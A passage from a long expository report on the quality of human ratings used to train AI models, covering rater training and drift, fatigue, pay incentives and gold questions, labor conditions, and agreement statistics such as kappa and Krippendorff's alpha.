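Suppose one rater believes the tenant's deadline is 14 days, another 21 and a third 30. A trainer tells them all that it is 30. They now agree, but if the correct answer is 14 days, they all make the same mistake on every item about the deadline. Before the training, a developer would have noticed the disagreement and might have looked up the law.

Training is most likely to go wrong in this way when it continues until the raters agree. For *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), nine annotators labeled persuasive techniques in articles. They met after each round to discuss their differences, and the team kept revising the guidelines and holding discussions until agreement was satisfactory. The discussions may well have clarified ambiguities, but a group that talks until it agrees can also settle on the view of its most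 persistent member, and the final agreement score would look the same.

Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) found in *Annotating the Annotators* that agreement alone was an inadequate test of correctness in a similar project. Expert feedback also corrected some types of error better than others, so they recommend continued expert oversight and regular audits. A developer can detect the problem by keeping a set of expert-judged items out of the raters' training and tracking how often raters agree with one another and how often they match the experts on those items. If only agreement among the raters rises, they have probably learned to imitate one another.

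When a developer wants the public's views instead of an expert standard, training should explain the task and the terms without suggesting which verdict to give. Markiewicz and colleagues held a calibration session after the first 30 dialogues to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. They did not discuss any actual dialogue, to avoid influencing particular judgments.

### Three annotators and 3,565 tweets

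Even well-trained raters may not keep up their standard. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded a particularly steep decline. Three undergraduates labeled 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to determine. After two training rounds on 65 tweets, they labeled seven batches of 500.

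Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and about 68% at the end. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as excellent by a common convention but does not show the decline.

When the researchers looked for a cause of the falling agreement, they found that tweet length and doubts about a tweet's language made almost no difference. The annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But speed was a poor warning sign, because most of the acceleration came before agreement fell, and the annotators spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

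The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that annotators were labeling without much thought, but the change is small enough that a different mix of labels could explain it. If labels came in random order, in the same proportions as in the whole dataset, runs would average about 1.6 labels. The same calculation for a batch that was 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive gives about 1.8, even if the annotators were paying full attention.

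The strongest pattern involved timing:

| Time between the first and last annotator's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They connect the growing gaps to the university calendar. The fifth batch overlapped with end-of-term tests and deadlines, and the seventh stretched over a month toward the end of the semester. Busy students may have spread out their work and given it less thought.

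Gradual drift could also explain part of the decline. The annotators had no planned recalibration after training, so each could have changed how they separated negative from neutral in a different direction, and most of their disagreements were between those two labels. Random guessing is a less likely explanation. If it had caused the entire decline, the annotators' care level, θ, would have dropped from 1 to about 0.81, because agreement beyond chance shrinks with θ² when both people may be guessing. They would then have chosen "mixed" or "impossible to determine" quite often in the later batches, but disagreements involving those labels stayed rare throughout.

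None of this explains the value of 0.98 very well. Energy and standards don't change much within an hour, yet kappa was 0.80 for tweets the annotators labeled between one and 60 minutes apart. Three people working separately also probably wouldn't reach 901 tweets within a minute of one another. If one person took two seconds longer per tweet than another, they would be a minute apart after 30 tweets. Most likely, the annotators worked side by side for much of the early period, and they may have talked about the tweets or seen one another's screens. The paper describes their work as independent and says they had no access to one another's labels, but it does not test whether they sat together.

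If the annotators did confer, the first batches' high agreement was partly artificial, and the true decline was smaller than it looks. Short gaps were also concentrated in the early batches, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from everything else that changed over the project. Comparing short and long gaps within each batch would help, as would asking the annotators to relabel some early tweets alone.

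Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within about 48 hours or label the same tweets in shared online sessions. The short window is harmless and may prevent neglect, but shared sessions could raise kappa simply by letting annotators influence one another. They also suggest reporting agreement for each batch and having annotators repeat a few training items before starting the next one, neither of which carries that risk.

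### Fatigue over hours and months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found no comparable decline in a much larger group. They studied about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who described images, wrote questions about them or checked other people's answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. A worker's first five tasks predicted accuracy in the final tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

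These workers could rest or leave whenever they got tired or bored, so the figures exclude the work they would have done in that state. The tasks were also simple, and the researchers measured accuracy over each worker's whole time on the project, which could hide a decline at the end of every long session. The results suggest that months of rating need not wear people down if they control their own hours, but that doesn't justify a compulsory eight-hour shift.

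Raters can also find the work more tiring without doing it noticeably worse. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators rated their workload about a fifth higher after the final round than after the first, though their agreement had not fallen.

Laboratory studies of vigilance give more reason to worry about attention lapsing within a single session. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched a moving pointer for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps, missed more of them after the first half hour. Reading varied chatbot answers is less monotonous than that task, but scanning hundreds of mostly harmless answers for an occasional dangerous one is more similar to it.

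### When problems are rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a task modeled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses by inserting short bursts in which targets were common and volunteers were immediately told whether they were right.

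Levari and colleagues (2018) found an error in the opposite direction. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and, for some participants, gradually made blue dots rarer. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them or paid them to stay consistent. The same thing happened with threatening faces and with unethical research proposals, where people rejected more borderline proposals as clearly unethical ones became rarer.

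Robert Wilson argued in a 2018 response that people's familiar habit of judging each item against the previous ones can explain the result, without any special change in their concept of "blue" or "unethical". Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues (2021) suggested that feedback explains why the two lines of research differ. People who were told whether each answer was right tended to miss rare targets, while people who got no feedback tended to see too many.

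A safety rater could make either error, and the second makes models harder to compare. If a new model gives fewer harmful answers, raters may start marking milder answers as harmful, which would make the measured improvement smaller than the real one. A developer can check for this by mixing the same set of old answers into every round and seeing whether the raters' verdicts on them change.

### Time limits and disturbing material

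People who rate Google's products have described strict time limits. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that contractors checking answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. In 2025, a rater told the Guardian that her time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so a three-minute limit would leave about one minute to check the facts, and even a conscientious rater would have to rely on what sounded right.

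The Setswana annotators chose their own speed, so their results don't show that time limits are harmless. When a timer forces a rater to skip the search that would have exposed a wrong deadline, the developer caused the error, and neither training nor a more careful rater would prevent it.

Disturbing material strains raters in a different way. In 2023, Time magazine reported on Kenyan workers who labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The workers said they read 150–250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though their employer, Sama, said it was 70. One worker described recurring visions after reading a passage about the abuse of an animal in front of a child. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said that similar work had damaged their mental health.

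These reports concern harm to the workers but don't measure the accuracy of their labels. Repeated exposure might make a rater numb to milder cases, or lead them to skim passages they can't bear to read. A developer has good reason to limit the exposure in either case.

### Planning the work

The evidence for common working practices varies a great deal:

| Choice | Reasonable practice | What it rests on |
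|---|---|---|
| Session length | Short sessions, especially when raters are looking for rare problems | Laboratory vigilance studies; no direct test on AI ratings |
| Breaks | Let raters stop when they are tired, without losing pay | Stable accuracy among workers who set their own hours, which doesn't prove that breaks were the cause |
| Pace | Allow enough time to check facts, and don't reject work for speed alone | The Setswana timing data for the second half; the first half is common sense |
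| Item order | Give each rater a different random order | Experiments showing that order affects judgment; its value against fatigue is untested |
| Recalibration | Repeat a few fixed items before each batch | A sensible way to detect drift, without direct evidence that it prevents drift |
| Rare problems | Insert short practice blocks with many problems and immediate feedback | Experiments on visual search |
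| Disturbing material | Warn raters, cap daily exposure and let them decline it without penalty | Reports of harm to workers; the effect on accuracy is unknown |

A developer can cheaply test how session length affects its raters' accuracy. It can hide the same expert-judged items at random points in different raters' shifts, then compare accuracy across the hours of the shift.

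## Paying raters so that care is worth their while

Training and rest make careful work possible, but raters also need a reason to do it. Suppose two raters each submit 100 comparisons, one after reading every answer and the other after clicking at random. The employer can't see how much effort each rater made, and can't identify the guesser from any single label, because a guesser is right about half the time and a careful rater sometimes errs. If the employer pays a flat rate per comparison, the guesser finishes sooner and earns more per hour.

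Economists call this problem moral hazard. The usual remedy is to check some of the work and make part of the pay depend on the result.

### A bonus for passing gold questions

Liu and colleagues model this arrangement as a game with two moves. The employer first offers base pay, plus a bonus for passing a test made up of n gold questions. The rater then chooses a care level θ, knowing the terms. The rater's payoff is

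G(w) − E(θ)

where w is total pay, G(w) is what that money is worth to the rater, and E(θ) is the cost of the effort. Each extra dollar is worth slightly less than the one before, which makes the rater averse to risk. The employer's payoff is μ(θ) − w, where μ(θ) is the value of labels of that quality. The rater turns the job down if another use of the time would be better.

An employer who could see θ would pay for the level it wanted. The loss from imperfect monitoring is the employer's payoff in that case minus the best payoff it can get by relying on gold questions.

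### An example with 20 gold questions

Suppose a batch contains 100 comparisons, 20 of them gold questions, and a rater earns the bonus by getting at least 16 of the 20 right. A rater who reads a gold question carefully answers it correctly 95% of the time, and one who guesses is right 50% of the time. Careful reading takes two minutes longer per comparison than guessing, so reading the whole batch carefully takes an extra 200 minutes. If the rater values that time at $15 an hour, the extra care costs $50. For simplicity, suppose also that the rater is indifferent to risk.

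| Care level (θ) | Chance of passing | Cost of effort | Average gain from a $51 bonus, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | $0 | $0.30 |
| 0.5 | 32% | $25.00 | −$8.71 |
| 0.85 | 92% | $42.50 | $4.58 |
| 1 | 99.7% | $50.00 | $0.87 |

Base pay doesn't appear in the table because the rater gets it regardless of care. For full care to beat guessing, the bonus must be at least $50 / (0.997 − 0.006), or about $50.50; to beat half care, $37 is enough. A bonus of $51 meets both conditions but still doesn't make full care the best choice, because the rater can choose any care level, and reading 85% of the items pays better than reading them all.

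If the bonus is below about $46, the rater's best choice is to click at random. Just above that, it jumps to reading about 84% of the items. A $100 bonus raises this only to 92%. To make the last few items worth reading, the employer would have to offer about $495, because a rater who is already careful gains almost nothing from one more correct answer.

A stricter pass mark is much cheaper. If the rater needs 18 correct answers, a bonus of $55 makes full care the rater's best choice. But a fully careful rater will then lose the bonus through bad luck about one time in 13.

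The test also can't show whether a rater lacks care or knowledge. A rater who reads everything but knows only enough to get 80% of the gold questions right has a 63% chance of passing if the pass mark is 16 correct answers, and a 21% chance if it is 18. A larger bonus won't raise her score if she is already doing her best.

In many real jobs, a rater who fails also loses future work. The amount at stake may then be much larger than the bonus.

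### Why more gold questions help slowly

Liu and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail bonus, the loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. By this formula, going from 20 gold questions to 80 divides the loss by about 2.4.

This is surprisingly slow, because raters respond to the test. If a rater's level of care were fixed, the chance of misjudging it would fall exponentially as the employer added questions. But when the test becomes more precise, a rater can save effort by aiming closer to the pass mark with little risk of failing. To keep raters as careful as it wants, the employer has to set the pass mark just below that level of care, so a few careful raters still fail by bad luck. Raters who dislike risk want to be paid more to accept this, which raises the employer's costs.

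Paying in proportion to the score works better in theory. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so going from 20 gold questions to 80 divides it by four, and that no other form of contract shrinks it faster. In the example, paying $5.56 for each correct gold answer makes it worth raters' while to read every item. A guesser would still collect about $56 for ten lucky answers. The employer could offset this with lower base pay, but only if that left a decent wage. A pass mark, however, gives the employer more direct control over how much care raters take.

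Telling a fully careful rater from a somewhat careless one requires far more checking. *How Humans Help LLMs* found that, for three of four sets of preference data, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to do this, even if the expert knew exactly how the population would split on each pair. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, an employer who can afford that much checking could almost afford to hire the experts to do the rating.

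### What makes a good gold question

A gold question needs an answer that careful people agree on, or a rater can lose the bonus for having different tastes. It also has to look like the rest of the work, because raters who can spot the gold questions can answer only those carefully. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

They suggest finding candidates by having a reward model pick the pairs it is most certain about, then having experts remove the bad ones. In most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The expert check is still essential, since the reward model and the raters behind the data may make the same mistake, such as favoring long answers. The pairs the model is most certain about also tend to be easy, so a rater who gets them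 right has probably read them but may still be unable to judge a difficult pair.

Liu and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers for safety, two of which were checks. Half the participants got gold questions as their checks, and the other half got the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right.

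| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, among those who passed | Among those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The real gold questions separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, but with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment also did not test whether a bonus makes people more careful, because every participant was offered one. Two questions are too few to base pay on, since someone guessing would pass a quarter of the time.

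### When more pay buys better work

Higher pay sometimes produces more work but not better work. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk different rates for putting traffic photographs in order. Workers on higher rates sorted more sets, but no more accurately. They also thought the work deserved higher pay, so people at every rate felt slightly underpaid.

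Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that bonuses can improve quality on some tasks. Workers on the same site earned $0.50 for a short task, and some could earn another $1 for doing it well.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling errors in an article | Yes, by 0.42 errors per minute | 1.3 more errors found |
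| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute | More correct answers than under any flat payment |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No | No significant effect |

People copying handwriting already got 95.2% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech got only 75.4% right, but the bonus didn't help them either, probably because they couldn't make out the words however hard they listened. Similarly, a rater who knows no tenancy law and can't look it up can't judge answers about it any better by trying harder.

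Ho and colleagues suggest that employers run a small pilot at flat pay and check whether people who spend longer do better. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help. This first test is useful but not conclusive, because the people who take longer may also be more skilled.

The details of a bonus matter too:

- **Size.** A bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect on proofreading, and the benefit of larger bonuses tapered off. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that size alone made no difference, but Ho and colleagues point out that even its smallest bonus was four times the base pay. Quality did rise or fall when the bonus changed between two tasks, so cutting a bonus may make people less careful than they were before.
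- **Pass mark.** Workers did better when they had to find 25% or 75% of the errors that others found, but a mark of 100% brought no significant gain, perhaps because some people gave up.
- **Wording.** Workers who had to find "at least 5" errors found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25%, though with 20 errors in the article the two marks were nearly the same. An employer who announces a low number may be telling people how little they need to do.

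Paying every worker the extra dollar, however many errors they found, also led them to find 1.3 more. Ho and colleagues think this happened because workers feared the employer would reject poor work and pay nothing, so a higher payment gave them more to lose. The bonus achieved the same result for $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

A more recent study, *ChatBench* (2025), found only a small effect. People answered test questions alone or with a chatbot's help. In mathematics, a small bonus for each correct answer went with higher accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons. But the versions with and without the bonus were separate pilots, so something else may have differed between them.

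Clear instructions can improve raters' accuracy much more than a bonus can. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible to wheelchair users or not. Some saw detailed rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail, and others saw only a general standard. Half could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

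Detailed rules raised accuracy from 74.9% to 85.6%. The bonus raised it from 78.2% to 80.1%, and its effect was statistically significant only for people who had the detailed rules. People with the bonus also took 27% longer per photograph. The comparison favors the rules, because the researchers used them to decide which labels were correct. Someone who hadn't seen the rules and sensibly judged a ramp usable without a handrail was marked wrong, and no bonus could have helped them guess the handrail rule. Employers create the same problem when they offer raters money to meet a standard without explaining it.

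None of these experiments tested pay for expert raters over months of work. For short tasks, the evidence supports paying a noticeable bonus when raters can do the work well but aren't trying hard enough. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of people working with AI, recommends trying different bonus schemes in a pilot, since a large bonus may not improve the work.

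### Paying raters for agreement

Gold questions are expensive to prepare, and questions of taste have no correct answers to check against. An employer can instead pay raters for matching a colleague who judged the same item. This can reward care, since two people who read the item will usually agree more often than two who guess.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* tested social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. According to a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), two schemes did best, each adding almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. One penalized workers for disagreeing with others. The other used Bayesian truth serum, in which people answer a question and predict how others will answer it.

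Paying raters for agreement can reward a shared mistake. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the friendly answer that gives the tenant the wrong deadline, and each match with a colleague pays 10 cents. A rater who looks up the deadline and chooses the correct answer earns 3 cents on average. Choosing the friendly answer without checking would have earned her 7 cents and saved time. Raters can also collude, for instance by all choosing the first answer.

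Bayesian truth serum reduces the first problem by rewarding raters for answers that are more common than raters predicted. If raters expect 20% of their colleagues to choose the correct answer and 30% do, those who chose it earn a reward even though most raters rejected it. But if no rater knows the deadline, comparing their answers can't reveal it.

### Pay and conditions in 2026

Hourly pay ranges from about $14 for general raters to $1,000 for a few specialists, according to the headline of the Advisor Perspectives article. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and bankers, said in 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. But high rates don't guarantee a steady income. According to The Star, Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of $4 million a day, which averages about $133 each a day, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour.

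*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the most detailed recent account of ordinary raters in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, produced it with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and announced it in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Between April and July that year, the two groups surveyed 160 people who worked for 28 data firms and interviewed 15 of them.

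The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Many also did unpaid work:

- **Waiting.** About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents received pay for such time. At the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours would reduce real pay to less than $12 an hour.
- **Training and tests.** Training was unpaid for 26% of respondents and for 56% of independent contractors. More than half received nothing for the tests that qualified them for work.
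- **Suspensions.** Firms had suspended 31% of respondents, usually without pay. One person regained access after three months when a manager stepped in, and suspected that an automated system had flagged the account by mistake.

Only 14% said their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Bonuses and threats of dismissal can't direct raters' effort well if raters don't know what leads to either.

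These figures probably don't represent all American raters. The organizers found respondents through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The form for TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* listed supporting organizations "working to build worker power" as one of its goals. Some of the published figures also conflict. For example, the share of independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another. The survey didn't measure raters' accuracy, so it can't show how these conditions affect ratings.

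Some ways of paying raters discourage care. A worker at the data firm Telus described having five minutes to review a YouTube video, however long it was. If he took ten minutes, he was paid for only five. At $14 an hour, that would cut his real wage to $7 an hour. A bonus would have to make up this loss before it gave him any reason to be careful. A former worker at Outlier, another data firm, described a two-hour task that paid nothing unless the worker got the AI to misbehave before time ran out. A rater doing that task has a reason to report a doubtful case as misbehavior.

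Flat pay per item has a similar effect, since long or difficult items pay less per minute. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, recommends hourly rates based on how long the work takes in practice, with more pay for complex items.

Work can also appear and disappear suddenly. Workers at Mindrift, a data firm, told the Pulitzer Center that they competed for places on a project called Elephant by racing to post elephant emojis under an announcement. In November 2025, the press reported that Mercor had abruptly ended a project for Meta with thousands of contractors, then offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. In theory, the prospect of future work gives raters a strong reason to be careful, but that reason weakens if they expect the project to end however well they work.

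Some firms also require raters to install software that tracks their activity and takes screenshots. The software can show that someone was at the keyboard, and perhaps that they had a chatbot open, but not whether they thought about the answers.

### What the law requires

In the United States, raters who work as independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work, and they lack the protection that employees get from anti-discrimination laws.

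The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, gives more protection to people who work through digital platforms. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the worker has a right to an explanation. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, so it can apply to data firms. But it only covers work done inside the EU, so it doesn't protect a rater in Kenya, even when the client is European.

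The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, has been working on a global standard. In June 2025, its annual conference decided that the standard should consist of a convention, which binds only the countries that ratify it, and a non-binding recommendation. The conference scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026.

### What raters are owed and what improves ratings

Campaigners for better working conditions often argue that improving them would also produce better data. That may be true, but the evidence is thin, and the case for paying people for their time doesn't depend on it. Training is work, so raters should be paid for it even if an experiment showed that leaving it unpaid did no harm to accuracy.

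| Practice | Why raters may be owed it | Evidence that it improves ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for training, tests and waiting | The employer requires the time | No direct test |
| Paying for the time a task takes | Thorough work shouldn't lower a rater's wage | No direct test, though it removes a penalty for care |
| Higher flat pay | A decent living | Better proofreading and image comparison; more work but no better work in Mason and Watts's experiment |
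| A bonus for gold questions | Not owed, unless promised | Gains on some tasks where effort helps; little or none on others |
| Reasons for a suspension, and a way to appeal | Raters lose their income | No direct test |

Treating raters fairly can make their ratings worse. Ho and colleagues promised some proofreaders that they would be paid if they found just one error. Among proofreaders who couldn't earn a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer errors than those who weren't, apparently because they no longer feared losing their pay. But among those who could earn a bonus for good work, the promise made no significant difference. Employers may therefore be able to give raters secure base pay without getting worse work if they add a bonus that careful raters can expect to earn.

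## Measuring whether the ratings are any good

Gold questions help an employer decide who has earned a bonus, but they cover only items with settled answers. For other items, developers usually measure agreement. They give the same items to two or more raters and count how often the verdicts match, though the result is hard to interpret.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 answers, each marks 5% of them as harmful, and they agree on 94% of the answers. That is only 3.5 percentage points above the agreement expected if each had marked 5% at random. By chance, both would choose "harmless" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the answers and "harmful" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, for a total of 90.5%.

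Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. It is this low because each rater marked 50 answers as harmful, but only 20 of those were the same answers. When one rater flags an answer, the other flags it just 40% of the time. A developer who relies on either rater to catch harmful answers should worry about that 40%, which isn't apparent from the 94% overall agreement.

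Because so few answers are harmful, kappa is uncertain even with 1,000 answers. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.49. With 200 answers, the range would be about 0.1 to 0.65.

Kappa can also be low even when raters judge well. *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they know about a person's preferences, had two people check 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0, because someone who accepts everything would agree that often with anyone who accepts 199. The sample contained almost nothing to reject, so it couldn't show whether both raters would notice a bad pair.

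Other statistics estimate chance agreement differently, and the choice can change the result completely:

| Statistic | Assumption about chance | Where it fits | Result for the 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | Any labels, as a starting point | 0.94 |
| Randolph's kappa | Every label is equally likely | Labels that turn up about equally often | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Chance agreement is small when one label dominates | Very uneven labels, alongside kappa | 0.93 |
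| Cohen's kappa | Each rater has their own mix of labels | Two raters who label all the same items | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All raters share one pooled mix of labels | Any number of raters, even if some skipped items | 0.37 |

The figures reported earlier for the Setswana tweets are an example. Abdulmumin and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which treated their five labels as equally likely, although two labels made up 85% of the final dataset. A statistic based on the actual mix of labels would have given about 0.70 overall instead of 0.76.

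Researchers differ on how to report agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend chance-corrected scores instead of percentages. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, also reported raw agreement because its labels were very uneven. The safest course is to publish both, along with the count for each combination of labels, so that readers can calculate other measures themselves.

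### Scales, missing ratings and averages

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more, provided that every item gets the same number of ratings. On an ordered scale, weighted kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as closer to agreement than a 1 and a 5.

Krippendorff's alpha handles all of these cases, as well as gaps in the data:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

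*Counting on Consensus* describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two people label everything. Alpha and kappa match in the example above because both raters marked 5%, but alpha is slightly lower than kappa when one rater is stricter than the other.

For numerical scores, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the statistic that was so low for the three psychiatrists. It has several versions. If one rater always scores a point below another, the difference lowers the "absolute agreement" version but not the "consistency" version. A developer who only wants to rank answers can use the consistency version, but one who will reject every answer that scores below 3 needs absolute agreement.

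The ICC can also describe either one rater or the average of several, and these two figures can be very different. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, at about 0.97. That is good evidence about the group's average but very little evidence about any individual rater. If each rater's reliability were only 0.25, the average of 100 raters would still reach 0.97. Most preference data has only one or a few ratings per item, so the single-rater figure is usually the relevant one.

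### Published agreement rates

Three early projects published agreement figures that people still cite. Ouyang and colleagues reported how often InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another, and Bai and colleagues reported how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters. Meta measured rater agreement for Llama 2 in 2023 using Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales.

Newer figures come from research papers about particular datasets. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, people judged a sample of 300 pairs of answers. In *Play Favorites*, the raters were in-house staff trained on the project's guidelines. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports.

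| Project | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters with one another | 72.6% (screened), 77.3% (unscreened) |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with raters | About 63% |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Raters judging which model's answer was more helpful | AC2 of 0.37–0.55 |
| *TaP* | Raters with one another | Nearly 80% |
| *Play Favorites* | All three raters of an item | 81% |
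| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Pairs of experts | 71.4%, or a kappa of 0.43 |

These agreement figures can't be ranked, partly because getting three people to agree is harder than getting two to agree. The experts who compared research reports were unanimous on only 57.8% of pairs. A "tie" button also gives raters another way to disagree. Agreement varies by subject too, and the same experts reached a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts.

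As with GDPval's graders, agreement also depends on how different the answers are. Meta's figures were lowest when the two models were evenly matched.

Meta reported a much higher AC2, averaging 0.92, when raters judged whether Llama 2's answers were safe. Unsafe answers were rare, though, so the high score may not mean that raters agreed on which ones were unsafe. In the example of the 1,000 answers, AC1 was 0.93 even though the raters mostly flagged different ones.

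A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, though some researchers treat agreement among people as the most that a model could achieve. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, for example, calls its 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. When three experts split two to one, a model that sides with the majority matches two of them. If experts agree with each other 71.4% of the time, a model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time.

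### What agreement misses

Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by how violent they were. The rules led the coders to agree closely, which made the labels reliable. But the labels weren't valid, because the same rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A developer also has to send some items back to the same rater to check whether they give the same verdict twice, because agreement between people doesn't measure that. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with pairs of AI responses that people scored for similarity on a five-point scale. Raters saw some pairs again after a long gap, with the responses in reverse order, and every new score was within one point of the old one. Alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared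 with 0.61 for similarity of form. Since individual raters were consistent, the low agreement on meaning probably arose because they had different ideas of what it means for two texts to say the same thing.

Markiewicz and colleagues found a different pattern among people who labeled techniques of social influence. Alpha was about 0.32 between annotators and only 0.44 between each annotator's own first and second attempts. Experts were more consistent with themselves (0.51) than everyone else was (0.39). Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore have come from individuals labeling inconsistently, though some changed their labels because they had learned from the work in between.

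Repeats don't reveal why someone is inconsistent. A rater with perfectly firm preferences and a care level of θ would repeat a choice between two answers with probability

θ² + (1 − θ²)/2 = (1 + θ²)/2

because she reads the pair both times with probability θ², and otherwise matches herself half the time by luck. At θ = 0.6 this is 68%, the same rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found after three days. The participants in that study may have been careless, or they may have read everything and had no firm preference.

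A rater's fluent explanation is poor evidence of a considered choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people pick the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, described as the one they had selected. People failed to report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Many praised the answer they had turned down. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people may forget an unfamiliar text within seconds or be too polite to object.

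### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues give the fullest argument that ratings may not contain the preferences developers are looking for. They sort responses into four kinds:

- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no view and answers only because the task requires it. They recommend dropping such responses or giving them less weight.
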